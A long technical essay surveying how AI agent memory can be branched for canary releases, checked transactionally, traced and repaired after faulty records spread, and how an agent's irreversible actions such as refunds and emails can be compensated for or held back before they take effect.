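The shop should also be careful with a failed branch. When a data-processing job fails in GitLake, its branch stays open so engineers can investigate. Using a formal model of the system, Sheng and colleagues found that another agent could start a new branch from the failed one, finish its work there and merge it, which would put the failed job's partial results into the main tables. Similarly, if the shop started the next canary from the old canary's branch to save the 5,400 good records, the 600 bad ones would also reach the shared store at the next promotion. The shop could keep the failed branch for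 investigation but block anyone from branching off it.

### How well databases support branches

Database researchers became interested in branches because agents use so many of them. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents at Neon, which offers PostgreSQL databases with branches, created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. They give no sample size or period, so the ratios are only rough. The agents were mostly experimenting, for example by testing several ways to change some data and keeping one. Liu and colleagues expect that such branches will have to be reconciled with each other as well as with the main data.

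In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tested whether current databases can handle this. They designed five workloads based on what agents might do, such as developing software or searching for the transaction that caused a failure. In each step, the test program creates a branch, changes some data, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. Each database had two hours per workload. Among the databases with lasting branches, the best overall were Neon and Dolt, which is modelled on version control.

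| Workload | Steps required | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

Neon gives each active branch its own computing server. This keeps queries fast, but Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 active branches. Neon was also 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Dolt creates a branch almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No database completed all five workloads.

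These results are less discouraging for the shop than they seem, because a canary test needs one branch for two days, not a thousand branches for a few seconds each. Either database could provide that. In a separate test, having more branches didn't slow reads when only one was active. The benchmark is less informative about the canary's other needs. Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports both merging branches and listing the differences between them. The benchmark also assumes that nobody else is using the database, whereas the shop's stable version would write 57,000 records a day to the parent store.

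The shop couldn't get the same effect by leaving an ordinary database transaction open for two days. Ang and colleagues point out that long transactions force the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clean up, and that a transaction has no lasting name that a program could use to return to it later. Neon's branches have a similar storage problem, since Neon must keep old log entries as long as a branch depends on them.

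If an agent keeps its memories in files, BranchFS can isolate a canary's writes and later apply them with little computation. In Wang and Zheng's tests, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100, 1,000 or 10,000 files. Applying a branch's changes to the parent took 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for one megabyte. At 200 bytes each, the canary's 6,000 records would come to about 1.2 megabytes, so applying them would take a few milliseconds, while a person would need most of a working week to read them.

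BranchFS itself wouldn't suit a canary, because it makes the parent read-only while branches exist. At the shop, that would stop the stable version from writing any memories for two days. BranchFS also invalidates all other branches when one commits. These rules avoid conflicts and work well for an agent that tries three fixes for a bug and keeps whichever passes the tests first.

### Data outside the branch

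A branch isolates only the data in it, but an agent's work usually touches several systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that loads data in a Python program, inspects a database's schema, and tries out alternative schemas. If only the database is branched, the Python program keeps using the old, out-of-date schema. If only the Python program is branched, its experimental changes go into the database that all the branches share. The paper concludes that a branch has to include everything the session depends on, such as open files, cached data and database tables.

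The canary could bypass its branch in the same way. If it writes "customer has 60 days" in the comment field of an order, and the order system has no branch, the stable version reads the comment the next time the customer calls and may copy it into the shared memory. A cache of recent answers shared by both versions would have the same effect. The shop should list every place where the canary can write and every place where the stable version reads, and look for overlaps. For each overlap, it can add a branch, separate the two versions' entries, or stop the canary from writing there.

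The most thorough solution is to branch the whole operating system, including running programs and their memory. Ang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite to do this. In preliminary tests, it saved one gigabyte of files and program memory in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. But even such a branch can't include another company's service or a refund that has already reached a customer's bank. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back such external actions until the branch commits. That may work for a one-minute task, but customers won't wait for a reply until a two-day test ends.

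### Holding back a single write

A branch holds back all the canary's writes until the test ends. In *MemTX* (a different system from Cui and colleagues' MemTxn), Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to individual writes by every version of an agent. They argue that saving an observation and accepting it as true should be separate events. Most memory systems combine them, so one agent can issue a refund because of another agent's half-finished note.

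In MemTX, an agent opens a transaction, which takes a snapshot of the memory, and stages its new records in that transaction as "tentative". In normal settings, other agents can't read them yet. Each record contains a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "order 841", "refund status" and "eligible". It also has a source with an authority score, the writer's confidence, a period of validity, access permissions, and links to the records it came from. When the agent asks to commit, each record has to pass four checks.

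1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as a user's own statement does.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the record's period of validity.
3. **Conflict.** The software looks for a different value for the same subject and attribute. If another agent committed one after this transaction's snapshot, the new record is out of date and MemTX rejects it. Otherwise the source with more authority wins. If two sources have equal authority, MemTX sets the new record aside for a user to review. This check also rejects records based on withdrawn ones, and shared records based on private ones.
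4. **Dependencies.** None of the records behind this one, however far back, may be awaiting withdrawal.

MemTX also checks for tentative records before the agent makes a tool call that can't be undone, such as a refund or an email. If any exist outside the transaction's snapshot, including the agent's own, MemTX blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then commit or abandon its notes and try again. For transactions that developers have marked as having external effects, MemTX also requires at least one record in the snapshot to have reached the highest level of trust, which Li and colleagues call "action-safe".

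If a committed record turns out to be wrong, MemTX withdraws it and follows the links to everything based on it. It withdraws conclusions, sets aside summaries and index entries for the software to rebuild, and records that any reversible tool action must be offset. It lists irreversible actions as leaked. This works only where the agent recorded the links.

Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of the program, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found no violation of its rules. Earlier checking had found a bug in which abandoning a transaction failed to withdraw some dependent records.

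They then tested MemTX with five language models on 90 scripted cases. Sixty were traps, such as a false tool result or an outdated note that arrives late. The other 30 were legitimate tasks, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. A program that used no language model scored the results. They compared MemTX with eight other methods: five published designs, and versions of three of those designs with one MemTX feature added. A second set of 56 harder cases combined several problems. The table shows the share of cases each method handled correctly.

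| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best other method | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

On the main set, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did about equally well with MemTX and with the best alternative. In a further test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX was the only method that never led any model to take an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The other methods had harm rates from 12.5% to 50%. MemTX used at most 14% more text than the alternative that used the most, and it wasn't noticeably slower.

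Li and colleagues designed the test cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, and they programmed most of the competing methods themselves, so the margins would probably be smaller elsewhere. They report two serious gaps. In one group of cases, an agent copies private information into a shared summary without declaring the source, and then acts on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, because a check of declared links can't find an undeclared one. In another group, MemTX correctly rejects an outdated note, but the agent tries again in a new transaction. The new snapshot already contains the newer value, so the old note no longer counts as late and can take precedence if its source has more authority. This defeated the protection under every method with three of the five models.

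The main tests with language models also used only the weaker form of the action gate. Applying the stricter form to every transaction made little difference for the four better-performing models if the store already contained fully trusted records. If it didn't, the agents failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 harder cases, because MemTX hid the records they needed. A company that added MemTX to an existing memory would probably start without fully trusted records.

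MemTX would catch some of the shop's wrong refund periods but not others. If the canary tried to record "shop, refund period, 60 days", the conflict check would find "30 days" from the official policy and reject the new value. But if it wrote "Ana, refund deadline, 60 days after purchase", the check might find no existing record with that subject and attribute. The evidence check wouldn't help if the faulty version was confident. In the paper's tests, removing that check changed only one result, the number of conflicts the software had to examine.

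MemTX's staging also can't replace a branch. If all the canary's records stayed tentative for two days, the action gate would block every refund, including the stable version's. The shop could use both by having the canary commit its records to the branch after each conversation, then merging the branch after the test. MemTX would check individual records, and the branch would protect everyone else from the errors MemTX missed.

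### Customers who change versions, and effects on other agents

Isolation is unpleasant for customers if the shop assigns a version at random for each conversation. Someone who talks to the canary on Monday has a 95% chance of getting the stable version on Tuesday, which has no record of Monday's conversation. Pinning each customer to one version prevents this during the test. After a rollback, the canary's customers lose up to two days of memory unless the shop rebuilds it from the transcripts. The shop can reduce the loss by sending important changes, such as a new address that the customer has confirmed, directly to the order system, where both versions can read them. This deliberately bypasses the isolation, so it should apply only to a few fields that ordinary software can check.

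A harder objection is that an isolated test can't show how the canary's notes affect other agents. In the shared store, the stable version wrote 200 wrong records after reading the canary's notes. The branch prevents this, but it also keeps the shop from learning that the notes mislead other agents. After promotion, every agent that shares the store will read them.

The shop could look for this before merging by creating a second branch from the canary's branch and running a copy of the stable version there on recorded conversations, with no working tools. The stable version derived 200 wrong records from 38,000 conversations in two days. At the same rate, replaying 1,900 conversations would produce about ten, enough to notice if someone checked the new records. A replay is an imperfect test because the recorded customers can't respond to what the agent now says. The shop could also merge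 the notes of a few hundred customers first and watch what happens, though it would have to clean up if something went wrong.

Branches also become less useful with age. If the canary's view stays fixed at T, it falls behind the shared store by 57,000 records a day, or about 1.7 million a month. Its answers get worse because its information is old, and the shop might blame the new version. Rebasing every night would help. The shop could also make the comparison fairer by giving the stable version its own branch with another 5% of customers, so that both versions have the same disadvantage. Merging also gets harder with time. Memoir's developer notes that a memory from eight days ago may no longer matter, and that the tool can't flag this. A few days therefore seems a sensible limit for a branch, although a slow fault may take longer to appear.

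### Products that come close

No company appears to have documented a production system that gives a canary version's memory its own branch, merges it on promotion and discards it on failure. Some companies may do this privately, but for now the design combines parts that exist separately.

The agent company Letta has perhaps the nearest product to a canary with isolated writes. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a coding agent that keeps its memory as files under git. Helper agents each work in a separate copy of the files, for example to learn from part of the user's past conversations, and then merge their changes into the main memory. According to Letta's *MemFS*, git records every edit, and the helpers can work without holding up the main agent. But the copies are meant to let several helpers write at once, not to test a new version. The process that reviews recent conversations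 merges its notes automatically, so if it were faulty, its mistakes would reach the main memory without anyone's approval.

AMFS's *Git-like Timeline* lists branches, comparisons, merges, rollback and pull requests (merge proposals that others can review) for agent memory. Memoir can keep an experimental session's memories on a separate branch until the user merges them. A team could build a canary test with either tool but would have to write its own rules for conflicts. Anthropic's read-only stores are enough for a canary that can't write, and its per-user stores are enough for pinned customers. ChronoMem, which Su and colleagues built into Google's open-source agent framework, has only one line of history, so a canary and a stable version couldn't have separate histories.

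## Records that were derived from faulty records

The analogy with databases is weaker for derived records than for anything discussed so far. A migration applies a known rule to each row. If a script sets every refund deadline to the order date plus 60 days instead of 30, an engineer can run the same rule again, list the rows it changed and correct them. An agent's errors spread less predictably. The agent reads a wrong record, draws a conclusion from it and stores the conclusion as a new record, perhaps about another subject and in different words. If the store is shared, a version of the agent that works correctly does this too.

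### How the stable version adds 200 wrong records

Suppose the canary version writes record 5012 on Monday, and the stable version finds it on Tuesday while helping two other customers.

| Record | Written by | Text | Drawn from | Right under the 30-day policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5012 | Canary | Refunds are open for 60 days | (a mistake) | No |
| 8830 | Stable | Ben can still return his boots | Record 5012 and Ben's order, 40 days old | No |
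| 8831 | Stable | Carla can still return her lamp | Record 5012 and Carla's order, 10 days old | Yes |
| 9204 | Stable | Ben is due a refund of $80 | Record 8830 | No |

If the shop deletes record 5012, records 8830 and 9204 remain. A text search for "60 days" won't find them because neither mentions it, and a search for the canary's tag won't either because both have the stable version's tag. When Ben next writes, the agent reads that he is due $80 and has no reason to look up the refund period. The shop's 200 remaining wrong records are all like these two. Isolating the canary's writes would have prevented them only until the canary was promoted.

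Record 8831 was derived from the faulty record 5012 but happens to be correct, so deleting everything that depends on record 5012 would also remove some good records.

### What databases can trace and repeat

Databases also store results computed from other data. A materialised view is the saved result of a query, such as each customer's total spending. When someone corrects an order, the database can find and recalculate the total that includes it. This works because the query defines what the total depends on, and because adding the same numbers always gives the same result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compare agent memory with materialised views and with truth maintenance systems. Truth maintenance systems were a type of AI program from the 1970s that stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason failed.

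Web applications are closer to agents, because a program reads data, processes it and writes the result elsewhere. In *Data Recovery for Web Applications*, Akkuş and Goel (2010) studied a bug in Drupal, a program for running websites. When an administrator corrected a typo in a poll, the bug erased the list of who had voted, so people could vote twice. Of 118 requests to the site, seven needed undoing: the administrator's edit and six that depended on it. Undoing only the edit missed those six. Undoing every request that had read affected data would have caught them, but it would also have undone the other 111, because the error had spread through a table of login sessions that every request reads. Tracking individual fields through the program reduced these false alarms to 89, and telling the tool to ignore the session table and two others eliminated them.

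An agent's memory would have the same problem if every conversation loaded the same general notes. Any mistake in those notes would then be linked to everything the agent wrote afterwards.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*, went further by repeating the affected work. Their system, Warp, logs every request and query with its inputs and outputs. After a developer fixes a security hole, Warp rolls back the affected rows and runs the old requests again on the corrected program. It reruns later work only if that work used a result that has now changed. On a wiki, the logging reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24–27% and took up 2–3.2 GB a day. The more recent *Ancora* (2025) reports 99.9% recovery accuracy in tests with 20 attack scenarios on 10 web applications.

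These methods require recorded dependencies and repeatable computation. Warp replays the logged results of function calls that might return something different when rerun, and Akkuş and Goel's tool stops its analysis if a repeated request issues different queries. A language model's notes vary from run to run, so nearly every repeated conversation would seem to have changed, and a system like Warp would rerun almost everything that came after it.

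### Following the links from a faulty record

Wang and colleagues, whose tests on 150 failed agent runs came up earlier, adapted dependency tracing to agents. Their method has five steps.

1. It builds a graph from the agent's log, with arrows from each memory, tool result or claim to whatever used it.
2. It starts from the records known to be faulty and marks everything the arrows lead to. Coming later in the conversation isn't enough to mark a step.
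3. It clears any marked item that also has independent support, meaning at least one source outside the marked set.
4. It deletes the faulty records and sets aside unsupported derived records that repeat a wrong fact.
5. It reruns the step that wrote the faulty record and the affected steps that the last answer depended on.

In one test case, a support agent's summary correctly gave a 30-day refund window, but a later update wrongly changed it to 45 days. Twenty-one items could be traced back to that update. The repair deleted the bad summary, reran the update to get 30 days, and corrected the agent's answer. It kept four later memories that had other support.

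The strongest competing method asked a language model to read the failed run and plan the repair. In the table, a failure "came back" if a fresh agent with the repaired memory got the same question wrong. All these results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Method | Failed runs corrected | Corrected failures that came back | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
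| Repair planned by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Targeted repair without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.5 |
| Targeted repair that reruns nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Targeted repair corrected more runs than the competing method and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but more than twice as many of its corrected failures recurred. The recurrence rate was highest, at 78.1%, for old records that had survived a failed update. In these cases, the repair probably corrected the answer but did not always store the missing update.

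The results were different with two newer models. Fewer failures came back after targeted repair than after the competing method (9.1% against 10.8% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 6.1% against 19.6% with Qwen3.6-27B). But with Gemini, targeted repair lost its lead in corrected runs, falling one case behind. On 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several planted errors, targeted repair corrected 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and 5.9% of the failures came back.

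The method depends on the agent logging every link and on someone having already found the faulty records. The tests also provide little evidence about cleaning up derived records, because the links led to 143 of these records across the 150 cases and the method kept 141 of them as independently supported.

That leniency would be a problem for the shop. Record 8830, about Ben's boots, is based on the wrong refund period and the correct order date. One good source is enough to pass the check, so the record would stay. Wang and colleagues say they made the check lenient on purpose, and mention a similar case. A plan that fixes both a destination and a budget survives even if only its destination has a good source.

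### Dependent records and wrong records

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of this check, which repaired nothing. Each conclusion in the tests depended on two or four records, and each correction changed only one fact, so every conclusion still had an untouched source and the check kept it. The comparison is a little unfair to the original check, which was meant for cases where each piece of evidence is sufficient by itself. But many of a support agent's conclusions need several facts together, as Ben's does.

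The tests used 50 simulated histories. In each, an assistant that monitors a supply chain receives 24 facts, six of them wrong. It answers yes-or-no questions from these facts, stores the answers and uses some of them to answer later questions. The researchers check each fact 20 steps after it arrives and correct it if it is wrong.

Correcting a fact in the assistant's memory wasn't enough if a conclusion drawn from the old fact remained. On 462 questions asked after a correction, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, so the conclusion's content caused the drop, not the extra text. The drop was larger on a public benchmark of questions that take several lookups. Keeping a stored intermediate answer that an update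 had made wrong reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 92.1% to 55.3%.

Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact had become wrong, and the rest were still right, like Carla's lamp. If the shop's records had the same ratio, its 200 wrong derived records would be among roughly 800 that the stable version had based on the canary's mistakes.

The researchers also had a language model choose, when the assistant stored each conclusion, which records materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the dependent conclusions, but to 95–100% of the wrong ones. Random links, equal in number and with the same proportion of correct links, led to about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions, so the model had evidently picked links that were more useful for finding errors.

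### Which links a conclusion needs

Chae and colleagues explain this result with a certificate, a set of inputs that settles the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the shop pays for return shipping if the customer is a member OR the order was over $100. It accepts a return if the customer bought the item within the refund period AND hasn't used it.

| Rule | First condition | Second condition | Conclusion | Smallest certificate |
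|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | True | True | Yes | Either condition |
| OR | True | False | Yes | The first |
| OR | False | False | No | Both |
| AND | True | True | Yes | Both |
| AND | True | False | No | The second |
| AND | False | False | No | Either condition |

Ana is a member and her order came to $140. Either fact qualifies her for free return shipping, so the agent notes that she gets it and links the note only to her membership. If the order turns out to have been $90, the note is still right, and nobody needs to find it. If her membership turns out to have expired, the agent follows the link to the note and checks both facts again. Ana still qualifies because of the $140 order, but the agent has to replace the old link with one to the order. Otherwise, a later correction to the amount wouldn't lead the agent back to the note.

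The conclusion in Ben's case is "yes", which requires two conditions to hold, so it needs links to both the refund period and the condition of his boots. A correction to either can overturn it.

Chae and colleagues prove that certificates are enough to keep every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts. The proof assumes that the rules stay fixed, that the agent reasons correctly, and that it consults all the relevant facts when it reworks a conclusion, including those without a link. In the experiments, the links the language model chose contained a certificate for at least 99.8% of the correctly reasoned conclusions.

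A more obvious test, whether the conclusion would change without a given fact, misses links when there is more evidence than the conclusion needs. Suppose the shop calls a courier unreliable if at least two of its last four deliveries were late, and its records show three late ones. Correcting any one of those records doesn't change the verdict, so no links would be stored under this test. If two are corrected, the verdict is wrong, but no link leads to it from the corrected records. Links chosen this way led to about 83–85% of the wrong conclusions.

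Sometimes a derived record depends on every record used to produce it, so no link can be left out. To tell Ana whom to call about a parcel, the agent might look up the courier, then the courier's local depot, then the depot's phone number. A change at any step usually changes the answer. On the public benchmark, which consists of such chains, 94–100% of the affected intermediate answers became wrong, so nearly every link was necessary. A total also changes when any amount in it changes.

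Missing links did much more harm than false ones. When the researchers removed a random quarter of a complete set of links, repair reached only about 60% of the wrong conclusions. When they instead kept the complete set and added 50% more links, all false, repair still reached every wrong conclusion, but the assistant had to rework about 18 conclusions per history instead of 10.

Having a model choose the links also took a lot of computation. One model used about 102,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per history to save about 2,500 tokens of repair work. The tasks were short, and the balance might be better where each repair takes more work. But most teams would probably find it simpler to store a link to everything in the agent's context.

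### Noticing a change and working out the new value

Finding the affected records is useful only if the agent can then correct them. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately on a simulated year of a person's emails, calendar entries and other records. Some stored values depended on the person's own definitions. For instance, "important contacts" were people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

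When the person changed a definition used to derive values, a memory system that never detected the change got 7.5% of the changed values right. A system that detected nearly every change and had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, recalculate the values got 6.7%. Across the kinds of change tested, none of four open-weight models recalculated more than 25% of these values correctly, while ordinary code that applied the definitions got at least 91%. When given every relevant record, which took up to about 44,000 tokens per value, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8%, compared with 97.3% for the code. Having the small model write a program for each definition also closed most of the gap with the code after the underlying records changed.

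When the shop repairs its records, a person or a program can check whether Ben's order falls within 30 days more reliably than a small model can, and this costs much less than using a large one. The agent is better used for notes that no formula covers.

Xu and colleagues also tested links built from the records that the model cited when it wrote a value. These links missed 16.9% of the changed values after the underlying records changed, and 32.4% after a definition changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant only later. Suppose the agent writes "Dev rarely returns things", meaning fewer than three returns in 90 days, when he has made two. A third return within the 90 days makes the note wrong, but the agent couldn't have linked the note to a return that hadn't happened yet. The agent needs to store the note's rule and the range of data it covers, here all of Dev's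 returns in the last 90 days, so that the software can check the note when a new return arrives or an old one falls outside the 90 days.

### When it is better to read the source again

The shop can avoid some repairs by re-reading the source documents when it needs a conclusion, instead of storing the conclusion. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared re-reading with repairing memory. The task was to list patients' medications from intensive-care records after a document had been withdrawn or replaced. Repairing only the affected part of the memory used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of it. But in the main test, extracting, repairing and using the memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading, because the records were short.

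For records of about 10,000 tokens, using memory became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, though partly because the extraction step had cut some documents short. Re-reading only the documents relevant to the task was cheapest at every length.

When one prescription changed, both 7-billion-parameter models used the new dose for all 13 patients if they re-read the documents, but for only 8 or 9 if they used repaired or rebuilt memory. In every miss, the text the model received contained the new dose, so the repair had worked but the model left the dose out. Re-reading sometimes dropped other medications from the list, however. When success also required keeping all of those, re-reading succeeded for 9 patients with one model and 10 with the other, compared with 8 and 7 for repair, a difference small enough to be chance.

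Whether Ben can return his boots depends partly on a short policy and an order date, both of which the agent can look up. If the agent calculates the deadline each time instead of storing it, there is no record 8830 to repair. The only source for Ana's wish for phone calls is an old conversation, so it belongs in memory.

### What to store before a release

Every record that goes into memory needs links to its sources before anyone discovers a fault. When the agent writes a record, the software has an exact list of the records and documents it gave the model, but a month later someone would have to guess what was on it. The shop should store those identifiers with the new record, along with the conversation, the agent's version and the version of any policy the agent used. At ten links per record and 50 bytes per link, 60,000 records a day would add 30 megabytes daily.

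This would greatly reduce the work of a repair. At 20 seconds per record, a person could check 800 dependent records in about four and a half hours, but would need more than 600 hours to check all 114,000 records that the stable version wrote during the test.

The background process that merges records has to copy their links to the merged record. Chae and colleagues add that each record should contain a single claim where possible, because a long summary needs the links of every claim in it, and a change to any one of them makes the whole summary suspect. The general notes loaded in every conversation need separate treatment, for the same reason Drupal's session table did. The shop could leave them out of the links and have a person approve each change to them. Links should also move with the records. When Xu and colleagues exported a memory to another product without the data used to detect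 changes, the new product detected no later changes.

Even complete links can miss an error that a customer repeats in a later conversation. If Ben hears "60 days" from the canary on Monday and repeats it to the stable version on Tuesday, the resulting record links only to Tuesday's conversation. The shop could link each conversation to the same customer's earlier ones, but it would then have more records to check.

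The repair also has to follow a set order. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every affected record before rebuilding any, so that the agent can't use a bad one in the meantime, and puts records back only after checking them. When the links between records were complete, this reduced the agent's exposure to invalid memories from 69.8–94.3% to zero. *PACMI* marks dependent records for checking instead of deleting them, which would preserve Carla's record.

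The team can test this before the release by planting a wrong refund period in a copy of the store, running the stable version there on recorded conversations, and reading the new records to find the ones the error affected. If the stored links don't lead from the planted record to every affected record, the team has found the gap while the error exists only in the copy.

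## Actions already taken and faults discovered late

By the time the shop corrects the false record that Ben is due an $80 refund, the agent may already have paid him. Correcting the record doesn't bring the money back, and neither does restoring a snapshot from before the payment. These fixes also don't undo an email that Ben has read, or an employee's decision to approve an exchange after reading the agent's notes.

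Restoring the memory can even make things worse. If the agent noted the payment only in its memory, the restore removes that note and the agent may pay Ben again. Ding and colleagues report that after a restore, an agent's requests differ slightly from its earlier ones, so the receiving service treats them as new. The remedy is to log every irreversible action somewhere the restore doesn't touch. If the agent tries the action again, the software returns the logged result.

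### Sagas and compensating steps

Database researchers worked on a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database can cancel a half-finished transaction, but it usually locks the data involved until the transaction ends, and if that takes hours, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of short transactions, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately. For each one except the last, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

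T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

In the second sequence, the task stops after step j and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the compensating transaction cancels a seat booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the number from before the booking, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since then.

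Suppose the agent handles Ben's return as a saga of four steps. The first three succeed, but the warehouse system has its own copy of the 30-day rule and rejects the fourth.

| Step | Action | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a courier to collect the boots | Cancel the courier | A $4 cancellation fee |
| 2 | Refund $80 to Ben's card | Charge the card $80 | Two entries on Ben's statement |
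| 3 | Email Ben that he has his refund | Email a correction | Both emails |
| 4 | Register the return with the warehouse | (none needed) | A rejected request |

To compensate, the system sends the correction, charges the card and cancels the courier. The charge offsets the refund in full but doesn't erase it. The shop has still lost $4, and the changes have confused Ben.

Compensation can also fail. Ben's card may have expired, or his bank may refuse the charge. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a compensating transaction that fails because of an error in its code will probably fail again, leaving the system stuck. They suggest preparing an alternative step, which for Ben might be an invoice, or asking a person to fix the problem. Compensating in reverse order also means that the correction email goes out before anyone knows whether the charge will succeed, so if it tells Ben that the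 shop has taken the money back, it may be false too.

The shop could also have a manager override the warehouse's rule and finish the task instead of undoing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. It may well be the better choice for a small refund that the shop's own agent promised.

In this example, the warehouse revealed the mistake within seconds. If it had accepted the boots, the saga would have completed all four steps normally. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) covers this harder case, in which a transaction finishes without error and someone later discovers a reason why it should never have happened. By then, other transactions have used its results. In the paper's example, a customer returns goods, but the sale has already led the store to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Whether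 to cancel the order or remove the name depends on the store's policy, so the compensating transaction has to contain that policy. The result may differ from what would have happened without the sale.

### Agents that compensate for failed steps

A programmer can write compensating steps for a fixed sequence, but an agent often chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to agents by having a language model plan the whole task beforehand, including the compensating steps. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, instead let the agent work as usual and log every tool call. When a call fails, their software does the following:

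1. If the error looks temporary, it tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log from the newest call to the oldest and runs a compensating tool for each, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

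Developers can specify the compensating tools, or the software can ask a language model to identify them.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Two were about scheduling jobs on machines that break down. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

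| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Three bookings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the stronger GPT-5.4, the plain agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, but every system, including RAC, failed the booking task every time. Three runs are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a better model doesn't by itself make compensation reliable. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so its scores may differ from the original's. In an extra run without limits on cost, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

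On a larger set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97–100% of cases, depending on the industry, while the plain agent succeeded in 45–90%. Handing the customer to a person counted as a success if the agent left no side effects. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC on these tasks.

RAC has a serious gap for a shop whose agent sends emails. If it finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every harmless tool without a counterpart would interrupt normal work, but it means that RAC treats emailing a customer as being as harmless as displaying text on a screen. RAC also starts only after a tool failure, a timeout or an error that a developer has described to it. Ben's refund would trigger none of these if the warehouse accepted the boots. An engineer could still look up the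 refund in the log later and run its compensating step by hand.

### Checking an action before it happens

The shop would have less to compensate for if it checked actions before they took effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's external actions in an outbox until the task is ready to commit, and puts changes to local files in a temporary copy. At the end of the task, the system checks the whole chain of steps, then either releases everything or discards the file changes and cancels the waiting actions.

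Checking the whole chain can reveal problems that no single step shows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to coworkers. Each step is normal, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon records which results each action came from, so it can link the message to the key even if the summary has changed the wording.

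Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows of this kind. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon didn't reduce scores on two sets of ordinary tasks. When a person approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. Since the workflows were designed around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, the perfect score doesn't show how well Cordon would handle other mistakes.

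Cordon could have stopped Ben's refund if one of its rules had compared the order date with the shop's official policy. If the rule had used the agent's memory instead, it would have found the same 60 days and released the payment. MemTX's block on irreversible calls has a similar limit, because a false record no longer triggers the block once it has passed MemTX's checks.

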